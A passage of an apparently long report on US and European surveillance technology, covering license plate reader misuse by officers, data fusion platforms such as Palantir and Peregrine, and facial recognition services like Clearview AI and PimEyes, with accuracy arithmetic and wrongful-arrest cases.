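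Federal use of plate readers affects drivers who have done nothing wrong. In 2022 Alek Schott, of Houston, stayed overnight at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border and met a colleague there before a business meeting. The Border Patrol noticed the trip and asked sheriff's deputies near San Antonio to stop him. They held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Schott has sued. In February 2025, after a similar request, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver for doing 50 mph in a 45 mph zone and arrested him over cash that customers had paid his employer. Prosecutors brought no charges, but the employer estimates spending $20,000 on legal fees.

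It is unclear how often such stops find anything. One former agent told the Associated Press that 85 percent of stops in a California program had turned up contraband once he learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another part of the border knew of no successful stop based on plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in the car, the deputy who stopped Schott said, "nine times out of 10, this is what happens."

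### Officers who searched for their own reasons

The Washington Post's analysis of police and court records found at least 50 law enforcement officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. In 26 of these cases, investigators said the officers were spying on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases.

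In Haines City, Florida, an officer searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026, according to the investigation that led to his arrest. In Braselton, Georgia, the police chief looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. The former girlfriend learned the full extent only by entering her plate number on Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles search logs released under public records laws. She had little recourse within the department because he ran it, and a judge denied her a restraining order for lack of evidence. State investigators arrested the chief three months later, and he died before trial.

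The Institute for Justice keeps a broader count. It listed 170 incidents in late August 2026, according to *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026), and 279 by early December. The list covers more than stalking. It includes misread plates, one of which led police in Lexington, Kentucky, to an innocent couple's home at night with guns drawn, as well as unproven allegations and minor breaches, such as a Georgia deputy who looked himself up. The Institute has a stake in the argument because it is suing two cities over their cameras, but each entry links to a source.

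Investors and executives play down the problem. David Ulevitch, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called the number of cases "infinitesimally small" compared with the hundreds of thousands of officers in the country. Fifty officers is about one in 2,800 of the 140,000 active users Flock reports. Langley argues that the search logs make it possible to catch abusers, and that solving crimes is worth some misuse.

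But that rate includes only officers who were caught, and departments seldom looked for misuse. Few of the stalking cases came to light through internal checks, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. Usually a victim complained, and in some later cases a reporter spotted odd patterns in published logs. The reasons officers enter for their searches are often too vague to check. In Norfolk, Virginia, three entries, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

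Departments that check for misuse tend to find it. In April 2026, Flock introduced an optional feature that scans officers' searches for suspicious patterns, and the police department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after it flagged them. Only about one agency in four had turned it on by August. Georgia, which makes misuse of plate readers a crime, accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents on the Institute's August list. Other states probably have cases that nobody has found, since it is unlikely that a third of the country's misuse happens in Georgia.

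The counts also provide almost no information about lenders, homeowners' associations and other private users, whose searches outsiders can rarely inspect. The border agency told local governments in Texas and Arizona to withhold records about its program from the Associated Press. Town police dominate the list of known abusers partly because outsiders can check them.

### Crimes solved and crimes prevented

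Plate readers can help solve serious crimes. In December 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded eight at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. Police had no name or plate number, only a tip describing a gray Nissan with Florida plates. They searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month. The pictures showed the plate number, which led police to a rental company, and they traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire less than a week after the shooting. A live alert would not have helped, because nobody was looking for the car until after the attack, and the cameras would not have been much help without the tip.

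Cases like this do not show how often the records make a difference. Flock says it helped with more than a million criminal investigations last year, but some of those might have succeeded without its records. Independent figures are scarce, and the Congressional Research Service found no public data on how often plate records produce leads, help to justify arrests or are used as evidence in court.

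The research on prevention is weaker still. Lum and colleagues concluded in 2019 that police had adopted readers widely despite a lack of strong evidence that they prevent crime. Most agencies still used them mainly to find stolen cars, and few kept track of how they used them. But those agencies had about eight readers each, and dozens might have a much larger effect. Lum and colleagues called for research on what larger numbers achieve. Neither their results nor the company's figures show whether a dense network like Flock's reduces crime.

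The cities that have dropped Flock could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare their crime rates and clearance rates (the share of crimes that police solve) with those of similar cities that kept the cameras. The comparison would be less reliable than Lowande's study of the military equipment recall, because these cities chose to give up their cameras and may differ from the others in ways that affect crime.

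## Data fusion platforms: from intelligence analysts to police and banks

A license plate record shows where a car was but not who was driving it. To link the car to a person, police have to join that record to others, and data fusion platforms do this for them. Palantir Technologies built the best-known of these platforms for American intelligence analysts. Police and a bank were using it within about a year of the company's first government contract, and a former Palantir manager now sells a cheaper platform to town police.

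### How fusion works

Police departments keep arrest reports, traffic tickets, emergency calls and plate scans in separate systems, often from different suppliers. A fusion platform connects to these systems, reads their records and matches those that refer to the same person, car or address. If "Dan Dale" on a traffic ticket and "Daniel R. Dale" on an arrest report have the same birth date, the platform will probably treat them as one man. It also links people to the cars they own and the addresses they have given. Officers can then search all the records from one box and follow the links from one result to the next.

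In an invented example, somebody breaks into a pharmacy at 2 a.m., and a camera down the street records a passing car's plate. The vehicle register lists the owner as Ruth Dale, who is 71 and lives at 14 Elm Street. Nothing about her suggests burglary, but a four-year-old arrest report for shoplifting gives 14 Elm Street as Daniel Dale's home. An officer who types in the plate sees the car, Ruth, the address and Daniel on one screen. The officer now has a suspect, although no camera recorded him and no database places him near the pharmacy.

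A patient detective could have found Daniel by searching three systems in the right order. Fusion software does this in seconds, so officers can check every plate recorded near every burglary. It also spreads mistakes faster. Daniel may have moved out years ago, or the software may have merged the records of two men called Daniel Dale, an error an officer will not notice without opening the original records.

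In *Big Data Surveillance*, the sociologist Sarah Brayne (2017) describes a real search of this kind. Los Angeles police were investigating three thefts of copper wire. They drew a circle around each site in Palantir, entered the likely times, and searched for license plates that cameras had recorded at all three, which identified the car. Officers can also set up automatic searches. For example, they can draw a boundary on a map and get an alert on their phones whenever a new warrant appears inside it.

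### From PayPal to the CIA

Palantir's founders took their method from PayPal, which had given its fraud investigators software for following chains of suspicious transactions. Peter Thiel, who had helped start PayPal, thought the same approach could find terrorists, according to Washingtonian's *Killer App* (2012). He, Alex Karp and three others launched Palantir in 2004. The Defense Department had already tried to build a similar system, Total Information Awareness, but the project ended in 2003 amid a national debate about its goals. Palantir's founders went to its former director, John Poindexter, for advice.

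Venture capital firms turned Palantir down. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, reportedly put in about $2 million of the nearly $40 million that investors spent before the company earned anything. In-Q-Tel's introductions helped Palantir more than its money did. Over three years, Karp and another founder, Stephen Cohen, held more than 300 meetings with likely users, most of them low in the government hierarchy, and flew back to California after each trip to revise the software.

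The analysts wanted to search their own databases and find out what other agencies had, while the agencies wanted to keep secrets from people without the right clearance. Palantir therefore indexed each item so that the software would hide it from anyone not cleared to read it, and recorded what each user read or changed. The method came from the private sector, as Flock's cameras did, but intelligence agencies shaped the product.

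Palantir's first government contract came in 2008. Its main advance was a search tool that, unlike earlier tools, could scan many data sources at once, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How team of geeks cracked spy trade* (2009). In 2011 Immigration and Customs Enforcement used Palantir to hunt the drug cartel that had killed one of its agents. Seven months later officials bought licenses for 1,150 investigators and analysts at $7.5 million a year, or about $6,500 each.

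By 2012 some intelligence officials were complaining that Palantir's software struggled with very large databases and that arranging the data for it took a long time. Karp told staff that by the summer of 2015 the CIA was "recalcitrant" and the relationship with the NSA had ended, according to *Palantir's Relationship With America's Spies Has Been Worse Than You'd Think* (Alden, 2017). Companies made up for the agencies' lost enthusiasm and provided about 75 percent of Palantir's revenue by 2016, although government contracts are again the larger part, according to Fortune (2025).

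### Fusion centers and California's police

After 2001, states and cities set up fusion centers, offices where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence, with considerable help from federal grants. Brayne counted 78 of them. The one in Southern California started using Palantir in 2009, a year after the company's first government contract, and the Los Angeles Police Department began using it in 2011. By comparison, license plate readers had taken roughly a decade to spread from the Border Patrol to even a small share of local police.

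Smaller police forces could use Palantir without buying it. Between January 2012 and March 2017, about 300 cities with 7.9 million residents had access through the fusion center in Northern California, according to Vice's *300 Californian Cities Secretly Have Access to Palantir*. A police officer asked the center for help, and one of its agents ran the search and sent back the results. These could include a person's past addresses, Social Security number, movements recorded by license plate readers, and "possible associates." The cities did not have to disclose the arrangement, and it would not have appeared in their police budgets.

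Suppliers also pitched fusion to customers who had not asked for it. At industry conferences, Brayne saw salespeople demonstrate a military use and ask whether local police would like something similar. This happened more often than the exchange she had expected, in which police explained what they needed and salespeople said how their products could help.

### Who ends up in the Los Angeles databases

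Over two and a half years of studying the Los Angeles police, Brayne interviewed 75 people and rode along in patrol cars. Some divisions adopted the new systems while she was there, so she could watch their work change.

One police division scored people it considered likely to commit violent crime. A violent criminal record, gang affiliation, a past arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation each added five points, and every contact with police added one. Officers looked out for people with high scores, stopped them for things like jaywalking, and filled in a card about the conversation, which raised the score again. Brayne regards this as mostly a quantified version of an old practice.

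Brayne found a bigger change in who was in the databases. Palantir could put a person with a high score at the center of a diagram and show siblings, lovers, co-workers, housemates and anyone who shared a car registration, even if they had never met a police officer. Officers could also ask for an alert the next time one of these people came into contact with the police or another government agency. The diagrams and plate scans included people with no criminal justice history, although department and Palantir employees often told Brayne that only people with such a history were "in the system." In the invented case, Ruth Dale would be in the system because of her car and her address.

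Some of the data came from repossession firms, electronic toll passes and utility bills, and police were working on adding customers' names and phone numbers from pizza chains. Officers' own searches also became data. One detective told Brayne that "just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," and he checked how often other officers had looked up a name, on the theory that innocent people seldom attract much interest.

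Her evidence is strong on what officers could see and how they thought about it, but it doesn't show how often a link in a diagram led police to stop an innocent person, or whether the software reduced crime. She also chose Los Angeles because its police department was ahead of others, so most forces at the time probably had much less data.

### New Orleans

Palantir gave New Orleans its software for free and called this philanthropy. James Carville, a Democratic strategist and paid adviser to the company, brought Karp to meet Mayor Mitch Landrieu, who signed an agreement in February 2012. Because the city paid nothing, the deal did not go through public procurement or appear in a budget. The city council had no power to approve police contracts in any case. Its president learned of the program about six years later from Ali Winston, a reporter for The Verge, whose investigation was also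 published by Type Investigations.

The police gave the software records on gangs, ballistics, probation and jail phone calls, along with social media posts. They also had cards recording encounters with residents, including people they had not arrested. Officers filled in more than 70,000 of these cards in 2011 and 2012, when the police chief was using the number of cards to judge their performance. An analyst who had come from the CIA started with everyone shot between 2011 and 2013, followed their connections, and produced a list of about 3,900 people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot.

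The city called some of them to meetings where officials offered training and jobs and threatened prosecution for any new crime. Of the 308 people who attended by March 2017, seven completed vocational training and 32 found work at some point through a referral. Authorities later detained 50. Prosecutors charged 83 alleged gang members with racketeering in 16 months.

Murders fell for about two years, and Palantir took some of the credit. But Nicholas Corsaro and Robin Engel of the University of Cincinnati evaluated the city's strategy and found no statistically significant drop in the neighborhoods it targeted. Neither knew that Palantir was involved, although they had helped design a gang database that fed its software. Defense lawyers seem not to have known either. In one gang case, prosecutors handed over more than 60,000 pages of evidence without mentioning Palantir, according to a source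 familiar with the trial.

In 2014 a Palantir marketing executive used the gift to New Orleans as a selling point, citing "proven outcomes" there while trying to sell Chicago's police a $3 million package. Chicago already had its own system and did not buy. Two weeks after Winston's story appeared in 2018, the New Orleans mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement.

The Los Angeles police had also arranged their use of Palantir through a private police foundation. Like free trials of plate readers, such gifts avoid the payment that would normally bring the matter before elected officials.

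### JPMorgan

JPMorgan Chase became Palantir's first large customer in finance in 2009. The bank wanted to catch employees who misused its property or leaked its secrets. Peter Cavicchia, a former Secret Service agent, ran the program with a team of 120 Palantir engineers, according to American Banker's *A breach from within*, which summarizes a 2018 Bloomberg investigation. *Here Are the Orwellian Details of the U.S. Patent JPMorgan Got Approved* (Martens and Martens, 2022) puts the number at "as many as 120."

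The team used Metropolis, Palantir's product for businesses, to combine employees' emails, printer activity and the GPS locations of company phones. The data also included browser histories and transcripts of phone calls, according to SC Magazine. An algorithm looked for unusual behavior. Investigators had previously needed separate authorizations for several of the bank's security databases, but the new program gave Cavicchia access to them all at once.

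In 2013 The New York Times published leaked information about a federal investigation into whether JPMorgan had manipulated electricity markets. The bank looked for the source and had evidence that it may have been Frank Bisignano, its former chief operating officer, who had left to run the payments company First Data. Cavicchia used Metropolis to read emails about the search for the leaker, including some from top executives. The bank believed that he told Bisignano what the emails contained.

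Cavicchia negotiated a severance package, the bank forced him to resign, and he joined First Data. Senior executives disagreed about whether to file a suspicious activity report, the form banks use to alert the government to possible crimes, and the bank did not file one. JPMorgan declined to comment on Bloomberg's account, and First Data did not respond.

No judge or council had a say in the program, and the public learned of it five years late. It had monitored ordinary employees for years but ended only after senior executives discovered that it was monitoring them too. "Everyone's a suspect, so we monitored everything," one former member of the bank's security staff told Bloomberg. Martens and Martens point out that the bank then built its own monitoring system, so it kept the capability after losing the supplier.

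In 2010, at a law firm's request, employees of Palantir and two other intelligence contractors offered to compile dossiers on opponents of the US Chamber of Commerce. Palantir asked for $1.1 million. Hackers published the proposals in 2011, the project never went ahead, and Karp apologized. Washingtonian reports that he had apparently not known about the proposals.

### A cheaper version for town police

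Nick Noone ran Palantir's Special Operations business, including work on the platform that US forces used to track the Islamic State in Syria. He left in 2018 and founded Peregrine Technologies with Ben Rudolph, who had built data systems for the United Nations refugee agency. They developed the product inside the detective division of the police department in San Pablo, a small city near San Francisco, much as Palantir had developed its own with analysts. In *Peregrine*, a profile for the venture capital firm Contrary, Maini and Siddhi (2025) describe the company's aim as bringing the technology used against the Islamic State to local police.

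Peregrine's revenue rose from $3 million to $10 million in 2023. By June 2026 it had more than 400 customers, whose agencies serve about 125 million people, and investors valued it at $6.8 billion, according to Peregrine (2026). It has opened offices in Toronto and London and started trials with companies in financial services and travel. If the trials succeed, Peregrine will have followed Palantir from government work into the private sector.

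The Los Angeles police signed a contract with Peregrine in 2024, using money from a state grant for fighting organized retail theft. The contract, in the Los Angeles Police Department's *Real-Time Decision and Operations Management Platform for Public Safety Agencies* (2024), covers an unlimited number of users and joins records of crimes, traffic tickets, property and officers' locations. Peregrine was also to add body cameras and plate readers from Flock and two other suppliers. The price includes two billion plate scans a year, more than six times the total the department had collected by 2020.

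Peregrine often gets contracts without competitive bidding. Los Angeles decided competitive bidding was impractical because the work was expert and temporary. Peregrine had also pointed out that its earlier contract with Fremont lets other California governments buy from it without holding their own competitions. In Elk Grove, near Sacramento, police staff asked the council to skip formal bidding, according to Shrago (2025). Kansas City's police foundation gave the department $650,000 in December 2024 to begin its Peregrine project, according to KCUR's *The Kansas City Police Department is using AI drones* (2025).

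| Customer | Product | Price | Roughly per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement, 2011 | Palantir | $7.5 million a year for 1,150 users | $7.5 million | Washingtonian |
| Danish police and intelligence services, 2016 | Palantir | $14.8 million to $41.4 million over seven years | $2.1 million to $5.9 million | Type Investigations |
| Los Angeles police, 2024 | Peregrine | $2.79 million over three years | $931,000 | Los Angeles Police Department |
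| Kansas City police, 2024 | Peregrine | $650,000 gift to begin the project | Not stated | KCUR |
| Anaheim police, 2023 | Peregrine | $300,000 a year through 2027 | $300,000 | Maini and Siddhi |
| Elk Grove police, 2025 (proposed) | Peregrine | Up to $286,500 over about three years | $95,000 | Shrago |

The comparison is rough because these contracts cover different work and Los Angeles got half off Peregrine's standard price. Even so, the city pays about $100 a year per officer, while the immigration agency paid $6,500 per user. Others besides former Palantir staff could also offer low prices. When Fremont asked for bids in 2020, it received ten, ranging from $490,000 to $2.5 million over five years, and all three finalists bid under $750,000.

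Peregrine says that it does not collect new data or use facial recognition, and that it logs what every user does. The logs will deter misuse only if somebody reads them, as plate reader searches have shown. The company also publicizes falls in crime among its customers, including an 18 percent drop in violent crime that it links to a Kansas City program using its software. Murder fell in most large American cities over the same period, so without a comparison city such figures are not evidence that the software reduces crime. An independent evaluation did not support Palantir's claims about New Orleans.

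### Bad data and cancelled contracts

Connecting databases is slow work. Under the Los Angeles contract, 45 percent of the price is due when Peregrine finishes that stage, more than for any other. Brayne calls the work of merging records "invisible labor," and one civilian employee complained to her that everyone forgets the person who does it. Others doubted that the department had thought about why it was collecting so much data. A small force with messy records may get little from a fusion platform even if it can afford one.

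Several customers left Palantir for reasons unrelated to privacy. New York's police were reportedly in a dispute with the company in 2017 over the transfer of data at the end of their contract (Wilding and Milmo, *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network*). The Northern California fusion center planned to replace Palantir with software from SAS, an older analytics company. Los Angeles seems to have learned from such disputes, because its contract with Peregrine lets the city export its data free of charge. These terms make it easy to change suppliers, but changing suppliers does not reduce data fusion.

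Fear of federal immigration enforcement has stopped some purchases. Police in Charlottesville, Virginia, dropped their plans for Peregrine in 2025 after council members worried that immigration agents might use the data. In Durham, North Carolina, where police wanted a $500,000 contract, council member Javiera Caballero trusted the local police but not federal officials, according to Axios' *Durham police seek contract with Peregrine for real-time digital crime center*. Peregrine says it does not work with Immigration and Customs Enforcement and shares a customer's data only on that customer's instructions. Each police department therefore decides whether to share its data, and some departments have already broken state law by running license plate searches for federal agents.

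### Police fusion in Europe and the German ruling

In England, Bedfordshire's police and neighboring forces are testing a Palantir system that joins data from nine forces, with the aim of extending it nationally. It covers victims, witnesses and children as well as suspects, and its sensitive data includes political opinions and trade union membership, according to documents that Wilding and Milmo obtained. Palantir says that within eight days the system helped Bedfordshire's police find over 120 young people at risk of abuse or exploitation. Campaigners say police should not hold such profiles at all.

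Germany's highest court has examined the practice more closely than any American court. In 2018, the state of Hesse gave its police a legal basis for analyzing data with this kind of software, and Hamburg later passed a similar law. Civil liberties groups challenged both. On February 16, 2023, the court held that the provisions were unconstitutional because they gave police too much freedom to analyze people's data for crime prevention.

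The ruling applies to fusion itself, even when police collected every record lawfully. Fusing stored data interferes with the rights of everyone whose data is involved, according to the headnotes of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023). Ruth Dale would therefore have a constitutional interest in the search that led to Daniel. The seriousness of the interference depends partly on how police first obtained the data. It also depends on the kind and amount of data and the method of analysis, as Germany's data protection authorities stressed in DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023). The court said police should use the technology only where there is an "identifiable danger," according to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023). American law,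 by contrast, focuses mostly on how police got each record.

The court gave Hesse until September 30 to amend its law on automated data analysis and struck down Hamburg's, which police there had not yet used, according to VOI's *German Constitutional Court Says The Use Of Automated Data Analysis By Police*. The same day, Bavaria's interior minister promised to take the ruling into account in writing a legal basis for his state's planned system, as Euro Security's *New analysis system for the Bavarian police* (2023) reports. Hesse rewrote its law that summer and kept the software, and Bavaria passed its own law in 2024. German police can still join their databases, but state parliaments now have to decide which data police may use and for what kinds of danger.

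## Facial recognition: from government research to private search engines

A data fusion platform needs a name, an address or a license plate to start from. Facial recognition can supply the name when police have only a photograph. The CIA and the Defense Department paid for much of the early research, and for decades only governments had enough photos with names attached to make a search useful. Then a small company, Clearview AI, built a larger search engine from published methods and photos on the open web. Wealthy investors were among its first users, followed by local police and, soon after, national agencies.

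### How a face search works

Facial recognition software finds the face in a picture, then turns and resizes it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network converts the face into a list of numbers, usually several hundred, called a template. Its developers trained the network on many photos until two pictures of the same person produced similar lists and pictures of different people produced different ones. The individual numbers don't correspond to features a person would recognize, such as the width of a nose. The software scores how similar the template is to that of every face in a collection and returns the faces with the highest scores, often only those above a chosen threshold.

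A higher threshold makes the software return fewer strangers but miss more of the people it should find. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these products, measures both errors. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines the false negative rate as the share of searches for a person in the collection that fail to find them, and the false positive rate as the share of searches for a person not in the collection that return someone anyway.

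Detectives often search without a similarity threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of faces, however poor the likeness, and a human reviewer has to pick the right one or reject them all, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, a company that enters the tests. If the culprit is not in the collection, everyone on the list is innocent, and the person at the top may closely resemble the culprit.

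### Why a bigger collection produces more false matches

The expected number of false matches in a search is the false match rate per comparison times the number of faces in the collection. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons, a search of one million faces will return about one false match on average, and a search of ten billion will return about 10,000. To get back to one false match, the company would have to raise the threshold until strangers matched only once in ten billion comparisons. The software would then miss more true matches, especially in poor photos.

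Police who scan crowds use far smaller collections, known as watchlists. McMillan (2026) reports in the newsletter article *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* that police scanned 56,534 faces against lists of 579 and 577 people during two six-hour operations in Peterborough, England, in May and June. The software raised ten alerts and officers confirmed nine, which leaves one false alert in roughly 33 million comparisons. At the same rate, a search of ten billion photos would still return about 300 strangers. One false alert is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and the figures leave out any wanted people the cameras missed.

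### From CIA contracts to driver's license photos

In 1964 Woodrow Bledsoe, a mathematician whose California company worked largely for the CIA, began trying to match photos of faces by computer. His method used the distances between facial features and could handle only about 40 pictures an hour, according to *About Face* (2021), a survey of how researchers have tested the technology.

For the next thirty years researchers were short of photos. They had to hire models and photographers, control the lighting and label each picture by hand. In 1993 the Defense Department started the Face Recognition Technology program (FERET), which photographed about 1,200 people, shared the pictures with laboratories and tested competing algorithms on the same images. Its 1996 collection was the first large one open to both university and company researchers. NIST later took over the testing.

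Police forces then began building their own systems. The sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, started one in 2001 with federal grants and later let other forces search it. By about 2011, officers in San Diego were using tablets to search faces. The FBI fully opened its mugshot search to state and local police in 2014. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the bureau's face search unit could draw on 411 million photos, including driver's license photos from 16 states. Private companies had no comparable source of faces with names attached.

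Social media changed facial recognition research. In 2007 researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild, the first collection of ordinary photos from the web, in which people squinted, turned away and stood in bad light. Neural networks began to beat older methods of recognizing images in 2012, and two years later Facebook's DeepFace program was about as good as people at judging whether two photos showed the same person. Researchers published their methods, and programmers shared working versions online for free.

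Google and Facebook could have offered a public face search before anyone else. Google's then chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that it was the one technology the company had built and decided to hold back. Facebook engineers attached a smartphone to the brim of a baseball cap, and it called out the name of the person the wearer looked at. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, explains in Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology* that both companies considered the technology too dangerous to release.

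### Clearview AI

In 2017, Hoan Ton-That, an app developer, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to New York's mayor Rudolph Giuliani, started the company that became Clearview AI. It copied photos from millions of sites, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and Venmo. A user uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other photos of that person, with links to the pages they came from. The pages often reveal the person's name, employer and friends.

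Hill expected to find a technical genius behind Clearview but never did. In The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"* (2023), she calls its achievement "not a technological breakthrough" but an ethical one, because the company was willing to do what others were not. Federal money had paid for some of the research behind the published methods, but no agency had to give Clearview software, photos or a contract.

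Clearview AI's early users included billionaires and investment firms it had approached for money, who were not accountable to anyone for the searches they ran. In WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy*, Kashmir Hill names Peter Thiel, the Palantir co-founder, and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

Schwartz was emailing a New York police inspector by October 2018, and the department signed up for a trial that ran from December 2018 to March 2019. Officers kept using the app after the trial ended, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Hard Right-Linked Clearview AI Asked NYPD to Woo Non-Profit* (2022).

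In February 2020 somebody stole Clearview's client list, the company confirmed to Fortune (2020). BuzzFeed News obtained documents that listed Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the Justice Department, Best Buy, Macy's and a sovereign wealth fund in the United Arab Emirates. People at more than 2,200 police departments, government agencies and companies in 27 countries had used the software, according to Boing Boing's *Clearview AI clients* (2020). Clearview had therefore reached national agencies within about 14 months of the start of the New York trial. License plate readers had spread in the other direction, far more slowly.

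Clearview spread so fast partly because individual officers could try it without buying it. When BuzzFeed News later asked public agencies about their use of it, 1,161 did not respond. According to FlowingData's *Public agencies using facial recognition software without oversight* (2021), agencies that admitted using it often said their employees had done so without their superiors' knowledge. As with other free trials, city councils had no contract to review.

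National agencies then became steady customers. A Homeland Security officer was trying to identify a man in a photo of child sexual abuse that investigators had found in a Syrian user's account. The electrical outlets suggested that the photo was taken in the United States. Clearview found the man in the background of someone else's Instagram photo, behind the counter of a supplements stand. The officer called the supplements company and traced him to Las Vegas, where he was arrested. That success led the department to subscribe. By 2023 the FBI also had a contract, the Army and Air Force had funded the company, and Ukraine was using the software for free to identify dead Russian soldiers.

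A 2022 court settlement barred Clearview from most sales to private companies, so its market is now mainly government. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a new contract in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the software months before it announced it wanted six accounts for missing-person cases, as Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*.

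Clearview AI is also testing an AI tool that would research a matched person's background and associates, according to Kimery's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (2026). It would let an officer go from a stranger's photo to a diagram of their relationships without a fusion platform or police records.

Clearview's photos are the part of its business that a competitor would find hardest to replace, and regulators have targeted them. Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview in 2022 and ordered it to delete data on British residents. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview is still fighting the order and argues that deletion could end its business.

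### PimEyes

Clearview's customers have to open an account as an organization, but anyone with an internet connection can use PimEyes, a search engine that two Polish programmers launched in 2017. In 2022 a subscription cost about $30 a month. PimEyes tells people to search only for their own faces but does not check whose picture they upload. It is weaker than Clearview because it returns links instead of names and says it leaves out social media. Clearview's collection has grown from 30 billion photos in 2023 to 60 billion, the figure in the title of Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*.

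A link to an employer's staff page may be enough for a stalker to find someone. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected PimEyes to camera glasses, a language model and public address listings. They could look at strangers on the subway and learn their names and often where they lived. The students did not release the program, but every part of it was already on sale or free. Hill worries that protesters could identify women they photograph leaving an abortion clinic, and that someone with a grudge could track down a stranger after a brief quarrel in public. The victims would probably never learn how the other person had found them.

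### Accuracy in tests and on the street

The best programs now make very few mistakes on good photos. In July 2024 a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of the people it should have found in one of NIST's tests, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier to police and border agencies, came first in the latest mugshot tests, which include a collection of 12 million people, and says it cut its errors on border photos by more than 40 percent in a year.

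Mugshots and visa photos show a person facing the camera in even light. A shop's camera usually hangs above head height and films people who are walking, looking down or wearing hats. The picture on the watchlist may also be a still from such a camera. In a Miami police control room, Hill saw one camera that could zoom in on people from the top of a hotel and others whose images were too grainy for a face search.

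As with license plates and hot lists, very few of the people who pass a camera are on the watchlist, so false alerts can outnumber true ones. Suppose 100,000 customers enter a chain's stores in a day and 20 of them are on its list. Software that finds all 20 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will produce about 120 alerts, about 100 of them wrong. Lowering that error rate does more to make alerts reliable than finding every person on the list.

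Early programs did worse on women, children, older people and people with darker skin, largely because developers had trained them on photos of white men. The gap has narrowed as companies have trained on more varied photos, but studies still find higher false match rates for some groups.

### Wrongful arrests

American police have arrested at least 15 people after false facial recognition matches. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler, ACLU, spring 2026) gives the name, place and date for 14. It omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested over check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets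 Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

Fifteen is a minimum, because it covers only cases that became public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine by March 2026. New York's police deny making any false arrests because of face matches, but Yu and Wessler's list includes one there. Nobody publishes a national total of face searches, so the share that lead to wrongful arrests is unknown. Of the ten cases public by August 2025, nine involved Black people, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. More white people have appeared on the list since.

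The face search that led to the arrest of Kimberlee Williams began with a bank investigator, not the police. Somebody had impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrawn thousands of dollars. The investigator sent a security camera picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. The investigator told one county's detectives only that the match came from facial recognition software, and told two other counties that the suspect had been "recognized." Detectives compared the photos, thought they looked alike and got warrants without telling the court about the software. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021. Her social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the thefts.

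A similar chain ran through public agencies in Florida. Police in Jacksonville Beach asked the Jacksonville sheriff's office for help, and the office used Pinellas County's facial recognition system and reported a 93 percent match with Robert Dillon. Police arrested him nine months after the incident, and prosecutors filed no charges, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Such a score measures how alike two pictures are, not the chance that they show the same man. The system runs IDEMIA's software, so a supplier that does well in government tests can still be involved in a wrongful arrest.

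Detectives have often confirmed a match by showing a witness a lineup of the person the software chose and several others who look less like the suspect. The witness almost inevitably picks the lookalike, and police treat the choice as independent evidence. Yu and Wessler link at least seven of the arrests to such lineups. Police also ignored obvious physical differences. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, although the suspect on video was not pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police wanted.

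Most departments already tell officers that a match is only a lead, as the Florence police did. The arrests show that this instruction is weak when nobody checks what officers do next. People who are wrongly arrested can at least sue. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, at gunpoint while she was babysitting, and she spent about six months in jail. She is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective.

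### Rite Aid and Madison Square Garden

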